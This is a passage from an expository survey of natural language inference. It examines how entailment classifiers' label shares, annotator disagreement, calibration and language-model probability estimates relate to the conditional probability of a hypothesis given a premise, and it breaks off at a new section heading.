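The system calculates one probability for the hypothesis and another for its negation, each with a prior close to zero. It labels the pair an entailment if the first is high and the second low, a contradiction if the reverse is true, and neutral if the two are similar. The two numbers would have to add up to 1 under a single probability function, but here both can be close to zero. They are better read as separate measures of the premise's support for the hypothesis and for its negation than as P(A | B) and P(not A | B).

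On SICK, the system labeled 85.1% of the test pairs correctly. The previous best was 84.6%, from a classifier by Lai and Hockenmaier that used overlaps between photographs among many other features. Most of the system's success came from knowledge about words. Logic with adjusted priors, and with the assumption that both sentences refer to the same things, reached 73.4%, and the classifier's rules raised this to 83.0%. Weighting the rules instead of treating them as certain added only 0.4 percentage points. The designers of SICK had tried to remove every pair that requires knowledge of the world, which the 2005 theorem prover had lacked.

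To score similarity, the system treats each sentence in turn as the premise and the other as the hypothesis. Ordinary logic is too strict for this, because "A man is singing in a bar" is false if any part of it is false, however much the two sentences share. For similarity, the group therefore switched to probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

### Proofs in both directions

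A failed proof also contains information about similarity, since it may have failed at the first step or the last. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2017), in *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs*, used this information to compare "A man is singing in a bar" with "A man is singing". The program first tries to prove the second sentence from the first. It breaks the second sentence into three parts, that there is a man, that there is singing and that the man is doing it, and finds all three in the first. It then tries to prove the first sentence from the second. This time there are five parts, and the premise lacks two of them, that there is a bar and that the singing takes place in it. The program looks for a dictionary rule that would supply these parts, finds none, then skips them and records that it did so.

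A regression model trained on human ratings combines such records from both directions with ordinary measures of word overlap. The table compares correlations with human ratings on SICK and on 1,500 pairs of sentences describing short videos.

| System | SICK | Video descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Beltagy and colleagues, soft logic | 0.714 | 0.830 |
| Yanaka and colleagues, proofs and word overlap | 0.838 | 0.853 |
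| Best other system in the comparison | 0.882 | 0.873 |

The best system on SICK was a neural network that used no logic. But proofs let one see why two sentences received their score, including when the score is wrong. For sentences about a woman putting a baby into a trash can and a person putting meat into a skillet, a version of the program that used only the proofs gave 3.3, while people gave 1, the lowest rating. The program had proved that each sentence entailed the other, using rules that babies are meat and trash cans are skillets.

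Whether the proofs succeed predicts similarity poorly. On SICK, the proof results alone had a correlation of 0.386 with the ratings, compared with 0.691 for the share of logical predicates that the two sentences have in common. This is partly because people can rate contradictory sentences as similar. They gave "There is no biker jumping in the air" and "A lone biker is jumping in the air" a rating of 4.2 out of 5, and 70% of the contradictory pairs in SICK have ratings of at least 3. The conditional probability P(A | B) is zero when A and B contradict each other, so a score that matches these ratings cannot be that probability.

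## Neural entailment classifiers and what their scores mean

The early entailment challenges had fewer than a thousand pairs each, and neural networks need far more. SNLI, Bowman and colleagues' collection of caption pairs, was the first large enough for a neural network to compete with other methods. About 2,500 crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, one per label for every caption, so the three labels are equally common. Four more people labelled each pair in a tenth of the collection, and a label became the official answer if at least three of the five people, including the writer, had chosen it. The remaining pairs have only the label the writer was aiming for.

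Captions describe visible scenes, so SNLI has few sentences about time, belief or obligation. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method to build MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten kinds of text, including novels, telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. People agreed on its labels about as often as on SNLI's, but programs labelled the pairs less accurately. One type of neural network was 87% accurate on SNLI and 72% accurate on MultiNLI.

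### From two sentences to three shares

Many NLI models build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. As Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, BERT joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the start and a separator after each sentence. It then computes a vector for each item in the sequence based on all the items, so each word of the hypothesis can affect the representation of the premise, and vice versa. The opening marker's vector represents the pair as a whole. Because the premise always comes first, swapping the two sentences can change the result.

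A final layer turns this vector into three numbers, r₁, r₂ and r₃, one for each label. They can be any size, so the model converts them into shares with a function called the softmax. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) states the formula, which for the first label is

share₁ = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)).

For example, suppose the numbers for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 2.64, 1.61 and 0. Their exponentials are about 14, 5 and 1, which add up to 20, so the shares are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Any three numbers would give positive shares that add up to 1, so looking like a set of probabilities is no evidence that the output is accurate.

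Accuracy can only come from training. For each training pair, the penalty is −log(the share the model gives the correct label). The penalty is 0.36 for a share of 0.70 and 3.0 for a share of 0.05. Suppose 100 people label the same pair, and 70 choose entailment, 25 neutral and 5 contradiction. The average penalty over these 100 labels is 0.75 if the model's shares are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. It is 1.10 if the model gives each label a third, and 1.40 if it gives entailment 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that the average penalty is smallest only when the model's shares equal the annotators' shares.

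### What the entailment share estimates

At best, then, the entailment share is the probability that an annotator who reads the pair will choose "entailment", rather than P(A | B), which is the probability that the hypothesis is true if the premise is true.

Given the premise "a coin was tossed", the hypothesis "it landed heads" has a probability of 0.5. But nearly every annotator will label the pair "neutral", because the coin might have landed either way. A perfect NLI model therefore gives entailment a score close to 0. The entailment score for "it landed tails" is also close to 0, although the probabilities of heads and tails must add up to 1.

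An entailment share of 0.5 describes a split among annotators, none of whom need think the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports 100 labels for a pair whose premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise. The hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty people chose entailment, meaning that they found the hypothesis definitely correct, and fifty chose neutral. An entailment share of 0.5 would therefore be exactly right for this pair.

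A high entailment score is good evidence that the hypothesis is probable. When Chen and colleagues asked people for probabilities instead of labels, SNLI's entailment pairs averaged 0.93, its neutral pairs 0.43 and its contradictions 0.02. A low entailment score is much less informative, because "neutral" covers nearly the whole range of probabilities. For example, SNLI labels two hypotheses neutral given that a man is singing into a microphone. People put the probability that he is performing a song at 95%, and the probability that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%.

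The shares also depend on how common each label was in training. Suppose we use a model trained on equal thirds to check claims of which 10% are entailments, 85% neutral and 5% contradictions. If the pairs with each label otherwise resemble the training pairs, we can correct the shares by multiplying each by the new frequency of its label and rescaling them to sum to 1. Shares of 0.70 for entailment, 0.25 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction become 0.070, 0.2125 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.285. Dividing by that sum gives about 0.25 for entailment and 0.75 for neutral, so the pair is probably neutral.

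### One score from three shares

To score with an NLI model, one has to turn its three shares into a single number. The table compares three common ways to do this and a fourth based on Chen and colleagues' averages. E, N and C are the shares of entailment, neutral and contradiction. The last two columns show two possible outputs for the coin, which differ by less than 0.01 in every share.

| Score | E = 0.70, N = 0.25, C = 0.05 | Coin: 0.010, 0.980, 0.010 | Coin: 0.019, 0.980, 0.001 |
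|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| E − C | 0.65 | 0 | 0.02 |
| E / (E + C) | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.93E + 0.43N + 0.02C | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The entailment share alone doesn't distinguish neutral from contradiction, since neither adds to the score. This is reasonable for checking a summary, where any claim the source doesn't support is a mistake, but it makes the share a bad estimate of the probability of heads.

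Subtracting the contradiction share from the entailment share gives a score between −1 and 1, with neutral at 0. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives E + N/2, which is 0.825 for the first column. This amounts to assigning every neutral hypothesis a probability of one half, which is correct for the coin but far too high for the national anthem.

Dividing E by E + C ignores neutral. The result is the probability that an annotator chooses entailment, given that the annotator does not choose neutral. When the neutral share is high, this probability depends on two tiny numbers and can be unstable, as the last two columns show. A program that reports only the ratio could present the coin as 95% likely to have landed heads.

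The fourth score replaces each label with its average probability. It is the most sensible of the four as an estimate of P(A | B), but it gives all clearly neutral hypotheses about the same value. In the 1,000 scenes, given that a girl is playing on a beach, the probability that "a child is playing soccer" is 0.1 and the probability that "someone is wearing shoes" is 0.6. If all annotators call both hypotheses neutral, a perfect model produces the same three shares for both, and no formula can recover the difference from those shares.

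### Sentence vectors and direction

A model that takes both sentences together has to run once for every ordered pair, so comparing 1,000 sentences with one another takes 999,000 runs. Computing one vector per sentence and then comparing the vectors takes much less computation, because the network runs only 1,000 times.

Williams and colleagues trained two models that separately encode the premise as a vector u and the hypothesis as a vector v. A classifier receives u, v, their difference u − v and the products of their corresponding entries. Swapping the sentences reverses the sign of u − v, so the classifier can learn that a girl playing on a beach entails a child playing but not vice versa. On MultiNLI, these models were right 65% and 67% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that also compares the words of the two sentences directly.

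People who want a quick similarity score often keep the vectors, discard the classifier and compute the cosine. But only the classifier treats premise and hypothesis differently, while the cosine is the same in either order. Training the vectors to produce a suitable cosine doesn't solve this. If the targets are 1 from the girl on the beach to the playing child and 0.1 in the other direction, the single value with the smallest squared error is their mean, 0.55. The vectors may still contain information about which sentence is more specific, but you can't determine that from their cosine.

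### Guessing the label without the premise

NLI models can also score well for reasons unrelated to entailment. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model that was given only the hypothesis, without the premise. It still labeled 69% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for a baseline that always chose the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 55%, compared with 35% for the baseline. It beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried.

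Crowd workers' habits are part of the explanation. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) illustrates them with a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker left out the people's gender and wrote that there are at least three people on the dock. For neutral, the worker added a purpose, that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For contradiction, the worker used "not", writing that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks.

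A model of P(A | B) would also learn something from the hypothesis alone, because vague statements have higher priors than detailed ones. Poliak and colleagues accept that background knowledge about the world may be a legitimate part of understanding language. But the word "not" doesn't make a sentence false, so a model that has learned the workers' habit of using it to write contradictions will give negative sentences too low an entailment score, whatever the premise.

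The problem persists in newer datasets. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tested three Hebrew collections, on which random guessing would be right a third of the time. Models that saw only the hypothesis were right between 41% and 58% of the time. The lowest figures, 41% and 42%, came from a collection for which no crowd workers wrote hypotheses to order. Its entailed hypotheses come from existing summaries, paraphrases and answered questions.

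### Word overlap

In 2005, Glickman and Dagan's formula gave "Harry was born in Iowa" a probability of 1 if the text said that he was not born there, because all the words matched. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that neural networks had learned something similar. They tested for three shortcuts:

- A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
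- A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- A premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

McCoy and colleagues' test, HANS, has 30,000 pairs, and each shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs that test it. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label, so guessing would be right half the time. The four models they tested, all trained on MultiNLI, were nearly always right when the shortcuts worked, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the shortcuts failed. Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts, since 2,158 of its pairs support the first one and only 261 contradict it.

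BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object swap places, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It labeled these pairs as entailments in either order, so a test of bidirectional entailment based on this model would treat the two sentences as having the same meaning. The size of the scores would not have revealed these errors, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half of the total.

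One remedy is to train the model alongside a second one that sees only the shortcuts. Training multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each label, so the main model gains little from learning the same shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) tested this with shortcuts discovered automatically. BERT's accuracy on the word-overlap pairs it should reject rose from 9.5% to 54%, with a spread of 19 points either way over three training runs. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell only from 84.6% to 83.7%. MultiNLI accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a model that relies on word overlap from one that relies on it much less. The experiment used a small version of BERT, and larger models may depend less on such shortcuts.

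Dataset designers can also remove pairs that are too easy to guess. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a test that looks only at the overlap in words and guesses entailment when it is high, contradiction when it is medium and neutral when it is low. This scored 57% before filtering and 40% on the hardest filtered set. (The score is F1, which combines missed labels and false alarms.)

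### When annotators disagree

An estimate of how annotators will vote is most useful when they disagree. The usual practice is to take the majority label as the truth and treat the rest as mistakes. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) checked whether that is justified by collecting an average of 39 usable ratings for each of 496 pairs, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true".

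Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement between raters was just noise, in which case the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. They fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings for each pair, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a substantial second group. Raters disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. More context did not resolve such disagreements. In a separate set of pairs, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.56 when raters saw a whole paragraph instead of a sentence, though this may be partly because longer texts are more tiring to judge.

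They then compared BERT's shares with the ratings, which they had converted to labels. They used only pairs for which BERT had chosen the majority label, but even on these the shares matched the ratings poorly. BERT's confidence depended more on the dataset than on the pair. On SNLI it typically gave nearly all of the total to one label, while on pairs from the second PASCAL challenge it nearly always divided the total among several.

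Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a larger scale with the ChaosNLI dataset. They selected 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise described a woman on a bench wearing headphones. The original majority had judged that the premise entailed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

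The table shows how far each set of shares was from the 100 annotators' shares, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Source of the shares | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Another 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Nine neural models | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| One third for each label | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MultiNLI pairs, assigning equal probability to every label would have done slightly better than any of the nine models. These pairs were chosen to be difficult, and the models' accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least.

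### Language models as annotators

General-purpose language models have no final layer with three labels, but one can still obtain shares from them. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers as its next word and rescales them to add up to 1. One can also ask several models for a label and count how many give each one.

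Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried the second method on 1,000 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, with nine models from seven companies. Each model differed from the human majority on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. Their combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli expresses this as a number of effective votes,

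k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent ones. Nine votes for entailment are therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones exist now.

Two newer but small models also did slightly worse than people on the Hebrew collection with the fewest giveaways. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* reports that, on 315 pairs, gemini-3.5-flash-lite matched the official label 80% of the time and gpt-5.4-mini 74%, while two human annotators reached 83% and 89%.

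### Calibration to votes

A classifier is well calibrated if the labels it gives a share of 0.7 are correct about 70% of the time. The standard fix for an overconfident model is temperature scaling, which divides the three numbers by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The order of the labels stays the same. The constant is the one that works best on a separate set of labelled examples.

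Tao and colleagues show that temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the examples used to fit it have only majority labels. If 70% of annotators choose entailment for every pair in some group, the majority label is always entailment, and the best score for predicting it is 1. In a simulation with such a group, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error against individual annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each example, instead of the majority's, worked about as well as using the full set of labels, and is easy for anyone who has kept the original labels.

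Poor calibration can make a score useless even for a yes-or-no decision. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an attempt to use an NLI model to detect user requests that contain several questions. The premise was the request, and the hypothesis was a description of such requests. The model gave every request an entailment score between 0.66 and 0.96, whether or not it contained several questions, so no threshold could separate the two kinds of request.

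A classifier calibrated to annotators' labels would still give the coin example an entailment score near 0, because almost no annotators would label it as entailment. Calibrating the classifier to P(A | B) requires examples with known outcomes or people's estimates of the probability.

### Unstated assumptions

Mu suspects that annotators and models accept too many inferences because they fill gaps in an argument without noticing. Mu proposes writing down the missing assumption and judging it separately. The assumption S and the premise B must together entail the hypothesis A, but S must not entail A by itself or contradict B. Inferring "A turtle moved" from "A turtle danced" requires the assumption that dancing is a kind of moving, which is clearly true. Inferring "A group of people strolling" from "A family walking with a soldier" requires the assumption that families who walk with soldiers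 always stroll. SNLI labels this second pair an entailment, but Mu rejects that label.

In terms of probability, this procedure puts a lower bound on P(A | B). B and S together entail A, so A is true in every world in which both are true, and P(A | B) is at least P(S | B). If the assumption S is plausible given B, the hypothesis A is therefore probable. A can still be probable when S is implausible, because it may be true for some other reason.

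Mu relabelled a sample of SNLI pairs in this way, which changed 20% of the labels. The new labels agreed slightly better with the probabilities people had given for the same pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.893 instead of 0.872. Mu then retrained an existing NLI model on part of the relabelled data. Its accuracy rose from 81.5% to 81.9% on the new test labels and fell from 91.9% to 91.5% on the old ones. Each change is about one pair in 270.

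For a more realistic test, Mu used 27 arguments from the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam in which candidates have to find the arguments' flaws. The conclusion of one argument is that demand for heating oil will rise in the northeastern United States, because homes there have traditionally used oil, winters have been cold and builders are putting up new houses. That conclusion depends, among other things, on people there still heating mainly with oil. The model should have rejected all 27 arguments, but it accepted 14 before retraining and 12 afterwards.

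An improvement of two arguments in 27 is weak evidence. If only two verdicts changed, and each was equally likely to change for better or worse, both would be improvements one time in four. The test also contains no sound arguments, so a model that rejected every argument would get a perfect score. Since the relabelling mostly changed labels from strong to weak, the retrained model may simply have become less likely to accept arguments in general.

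## Human probability judgements and models that predict them

The label "neutral" covers almost every probability, so Chen and colleagues took 61,597 premise-hypothesis pairs from SNLI and asked people how likely each hypothesis was to be true given its premise. Each annotator saw five pairs at a time, rated each with a slider and adjusted the five answers relative to one another. The slider had 10,000 steps, and a logistic function converted its position into a probability, so a step near 0 or 1 changed the probability much less than a step in the middle. This suits the way people judge chances, because the difference between 0% and 1% matters more to them than the difference between 50% and 51%. Each pair's final probability was the average of two or three people's ratings.

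All five hypotheses in the table have the label "neutral" in SNLI. Their premise is "A man is singing into a microphone."

| Hypothesis | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

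Contradictions also vary in how probable people judge them to be. One premise describes a wrestler in red who is crying and a wrestler in blue who is celebrating. The hypothesis "The wrestler in blue is undefeated" is labelled a contradiction in SNLI, but people gave it an average probability of 50%.

### Predicting the estimates

Chen and colleagues trained BERT on 55,517 of these pairs. They changed only the final layer of the usual NLI model, so that it produced one number between 0 and 1 instead of a probability for each of three labels. On the test pairs, this number correlated with people's estimates at 0.63. A model given only the hypothesis reached 0.41, so a good part of the result doesn't depend on the premise.

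To find out how well people predict one another, Chen and colleagues collected three new ratings for each pair in the development set, from annotators who had not seen that pair before. The new averages had a correlation of 0.70 with the old ones, compared with 0.64 for the model on the same pairs, so the model was close to human performance by this measure. But the new and old averages typically differed by 0.28 (as a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large differences). Each official probability is the average of only two or three people's ratings, so a model that came within 0.05 of every one would be reproducing those particular people's opinions.

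The model's worst mistakes were also unlike human ones. Given that a race car is sitting in the pits, it put the probability that the car is going fast at 0.72, while people put it at almost zero. Given that two girls are on an amusement park ride, it put the probability that they are screaming at 0.08, and people put it at 0.91.

### Label averages as weights

Suppose an ordinary NLI model gives shares of 0.70 for entailment, 0.25 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction. Weighting these by the average estimates for the three labels (0.927, 0.425 and 0.021) gives a probability of 0.76. The calculation assumes that a neutral vote means the same for every pair. But when 70% of annotators choose entailment, the hypothesis is probably a likely one, and those who chose neutral may have done so only because it isn't certain. If they would give it a probability of 0.95, the result is 0.89 instead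 of 0.76. In the national anthem example, the calculated probability is too high, at about 0.43, some seventy times the human estimate.

Chen and colleagues tested this substitute by using each label's average as the training target for the roughly 500,000 SNLI pairs without human estimates. A model trained on these pairs alone reached a correlation of 0.50 on the test set, although it had about nine times as many examples as the model that reached 0.63. Its predictions clustered around the three averages. The substitute was still useful as a first stage, because a model trained on these pairs and then on the human estimates reached 0.66.

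### Training a language model to give odds

In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained larger language models for the same job. Such a model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They therefore divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and gave each bin a token of its own. For a premise and hypothesis, the model gives every bin a share, and the shares add up to 1. The estimate is the expected value,

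estimate = Σⱼ (value of bin j) × (share of bin j).

Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into ten equal bins, each represented by its midpoint, and the correct answer is 0.78. If the training target were only the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the model would learn to answer 0.75. Wang and colleagues instead centre a bell curve on 0.78 and give each bin the share of the curve that falls inside it. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the bins with midpoints 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 get shares of about 0.05, 0.60, 0.34 and 0.01. The average of the midpoints, weighted by these shares, is 0.78, so even wide bins allow precise estimates.

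Chen and colleagues' estimates cover only photo captions. For other kinds of text, Wang and colleagues had four open language models reason about each pair and state a probability. Wang and colleagues kept the answers when they were close. If the answers differed widely, another language model scored the reasoning behind each, and answers with better scores counted for more in the training target.

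They also used pairs of cases for which people know only which case is likelier. Many came from δ-NLI, a dataset in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis either more or less likely. Training penalizes the model unless its estimate for the likelier case is higher by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1 and estimates of 0.60 for the likelier case and 0.55 for the other, the penalty is 0.05.

The table compares the finished 14-billion-parameter model with a smaller network trained only on Chen and colleagues' estimates and with the better of two prompted models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The first two rows show rank correlations, and the others show percentages of correct answers.

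| Test | Smaller network | Better prompted model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' human estimates | 0.707 | 0.699 | 0.812 |
| Rewritten science explanations (EntailmentBank) | 0.503 | 0.783 | 0.787 |
| Direction of an update (δ-NLI, photo captions) | 77.9 | 77.2 | 88.9 |
| More plausible of two alternatives (COPA) | 83.0 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Most plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 42.0 | 75.4 | 95.7 |
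| Common-sense questions, with the BIRD method | 65.0 | 76.8 | 89.8 |
| Common-sense questions, with explanation trees | 50.6 | 77.9 | 75.6 |

In BIRD, a language model lists factors that could affect an outcome. The estimator then supplies the probability of each factor given the text and the probability of the outcome given the factors, and a program combines these probabilities. The other method collects explanations for and against an answer and looks for the most consistent set.

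The finished model predicted the human estimates better than Chen and colleagues' own annotators, whose new ratings of the development pairs had a rank correlation of 0.727 with the old ones. This can happen because three people's ratings contain a lot of noise, while a model trained on tens of thousands of ratings can average out the noise and learn the annotators' habits.

Most of the large gains came from the ordered pairs. Without them, the model scored 75.5% on HellaSwag and 73.3% with BIRD. The training pairs came from HellaSwag and δ-NLI, so the gains on those tests partly reflect training on the same kind of question. The gain with BIRD is better evidence, since its questions were new to the model. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones exist now.

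The first five rows test only whether the estimates are in the right order, so halving every estimate would leave all five results unchanged. More recent work has examined whether such numbers behave like probabilities. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) has extended the task from text to video and audio.

### The probability of a sentence and the probability that it is true

A language model also produces probabilities without special training, by assigning one to every possible next token after a given text. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability that the model will continue the text with exactly that sentence. If the text is the premise B and the sentence is the hypothesis A, this product measures how likely A is to come next, rather than P(A | B), the probability that A is true given B.

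If "A girl is playing on a beach" is true, then "A child is playing" is certain to be true. But a good language model gives the second sentence a tiny probability of following the first, because hardly any writer would add something the reader already knows. Length also lowers a sentence's probability, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of about 0.001. The probabilities of all possible continuations also add up to 1, although any number of hypotheses can be true at the same time.

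Word choice has a similar effect. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a string's probability as the result of both what people want to say and how they say it. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" are true in the same worlds, but a language model can give them different probabilities.

Adding up the probabilities of different phrasings removes part of this problem. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. With one prompt, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. With a reworded prompt, the values are 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for the two phrases, which both mean the case is urgent, is 0.60 with either prompt.

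Even this total is only the probability that the model will write something urgent. Dixon therefore fits a correction on cases with known probabilities, which in the medical example might turn 0.60 into 0.51. In simulated cases with exact probabilities, the uncertainty in the raw phrase probabilities barely correlated with the true uncertainty. After the correction, the correlation was 0.74. The corrected estimates stayed within a small margin when the prompt was paraphrased in 94% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Placing the evidence before the definitions lowered these rates to 71% and 81%.

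Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose asking the model a question about the statement instead. The question is "Is it the case that p?", and the model's credence, or strength of belief, in p is

P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

Suppose answers such as "yes" and "sure" have a total probability of 0.6, answers such as "no" have 0.2, and evasive answers have the remaining 0.2. The credence is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. With a premise B placed before the question about hypothesis A, the same formula estimates P(A | B), and the estimate no longer depends on how natural A would sound as the next sentence.

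Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no credences, because it has no internal states whose purpose is to be true. Training for truthful answers may create such states. Their formula produces a number for either kind of model, so the number alone is not evidence of a belief.

### Answers that should add up

If such numbers are probabilities, the answers to related questions must be consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested this on 100 pairs from ChaosNLI and 60 medical research questions. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did *not* apply. The two probabilities should add up to 1.

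For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, they calculated the share of "yes" among "yes" and "no", a simple version of Hofweber and colleagues' formula. The sums differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 cases "no" had the larger share for both questions. When the model wrote out a probability instead, the average difference was 0.122. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities rather than text, it was 0.064, about five times what variation between repeated calls would explain. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

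Well-calibrated probabilities can still be incoherent, because calibration is measured over many claims, while coherence requires the probabilities that a single claim is true and that it is false to add up to 1. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and a program gives every claim a probability of 0.5. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If the same program is asked whether each claim is *false* and always answers correctly with 0 or 1, those answers are perfectly calibrated too. Yet the two probabilities add up to 0.5 for every true claim and 1.5 for every false one.

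Li and colleagues' questions are about labels, so even coherent answers would not be estimates of P(A | B). Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested conditional probabilities more directly. In some of the items, a model sees reports about a claim and a record of how often each source has been right. It then answers separate questions about the claim, about whether a source is careful, and about the claim given each kind of source. The answers should satisfy

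P(claim) = P(claim | careful) × P(careful) + P(claim | careless) × P(careless).

If a model assigns a source a 0.6 probability of being careful, and a claim a probability of 0.9 given a careful source and 0.5 given a careless one, then the claim's overall probability should be (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74. If the model gives 0.65 when asked for that probability directly, its estimates are inconsistent by 9 percentage points.

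Of the seven models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. All seven did well on calculations when the text stated every number. The gaps were largest for claims that had several linked parts and evidence expressed in words such as "usually". On these claims, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap large enough to move a probability from 50% to 69%. Potash also reworded the questions to see whether the gaps were random. For Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a substantial part of the inconsistency remained, so averaging over several wordings would not remove it.

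Every item had a known correct answer, so Potash could compare coherence with accuracy. Within each model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because when two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. The gap is therefore a useful warning of error when the correct answer is unknown.

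### Direct and joint-based estimates

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared two ways to obtain a conditional probability from inside a language model. They wanted to know whether a model's support for a statement persists when the statement is combined with others that the model does not reject. To measure support, they trained classifiers on the models' internal activations to sort statements into true, false and neither.

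- The direct estimate comes from the sentence "Given x, P." It is the probability that the classifier assigns to "true".
- The joint-based estimate comes from the sentence "x and P." The classifier assigns probabilities to all nine combinations of true, false and neither for the two statements, and a formula then calculates the conditional probability.

The 1,000 scenes show how the direct estimate and the joint-based formula differ. Let x be "a girl is playing on a beach" and P be "a child is playing soccer". The rules that Dies and colleagues use for conditionals resemble Adams's bet, so "Given x, P" is true in 2 scenes, false in 18 and neither in 980. A perfect direct estimate is therefore 2/1,000 = 0.002. The joint-based formula leaves out the cases that are neither and gives 2/20 = 0.1, which is the ordinary conditional probability. Dies and colleagues deliberately use the first number,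 so that a move from "true" to "neither" counts as a loss of support. But a coherent direct estimate cannot exceed the probability of P alone, so no premise can count as support for a statement.

Across 12 models and three subjects, direct estimates were exactly coherent with the estimates for the individual statements in at most 0.21% of statement pairs. Most needed only a small adjustment, with a median of 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for medical uses of drugs and 0.062 for word definitions. Both methods ranked the stability of beliefs in a broadly similar order, but the joint-based scores were compressed towards 1. The joint-based estimates also changed when "x and P" became "P and x", although the two are logically equivalent.

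The small adjustments are weaker evidence than they seem, because Dies and colleagues based the training labels only on the truth values of the two statements. The classifiers therefore had no examples showing when one statement is evidence for another, which is the relation that makes P(A | B) differ from P(A).

### New information

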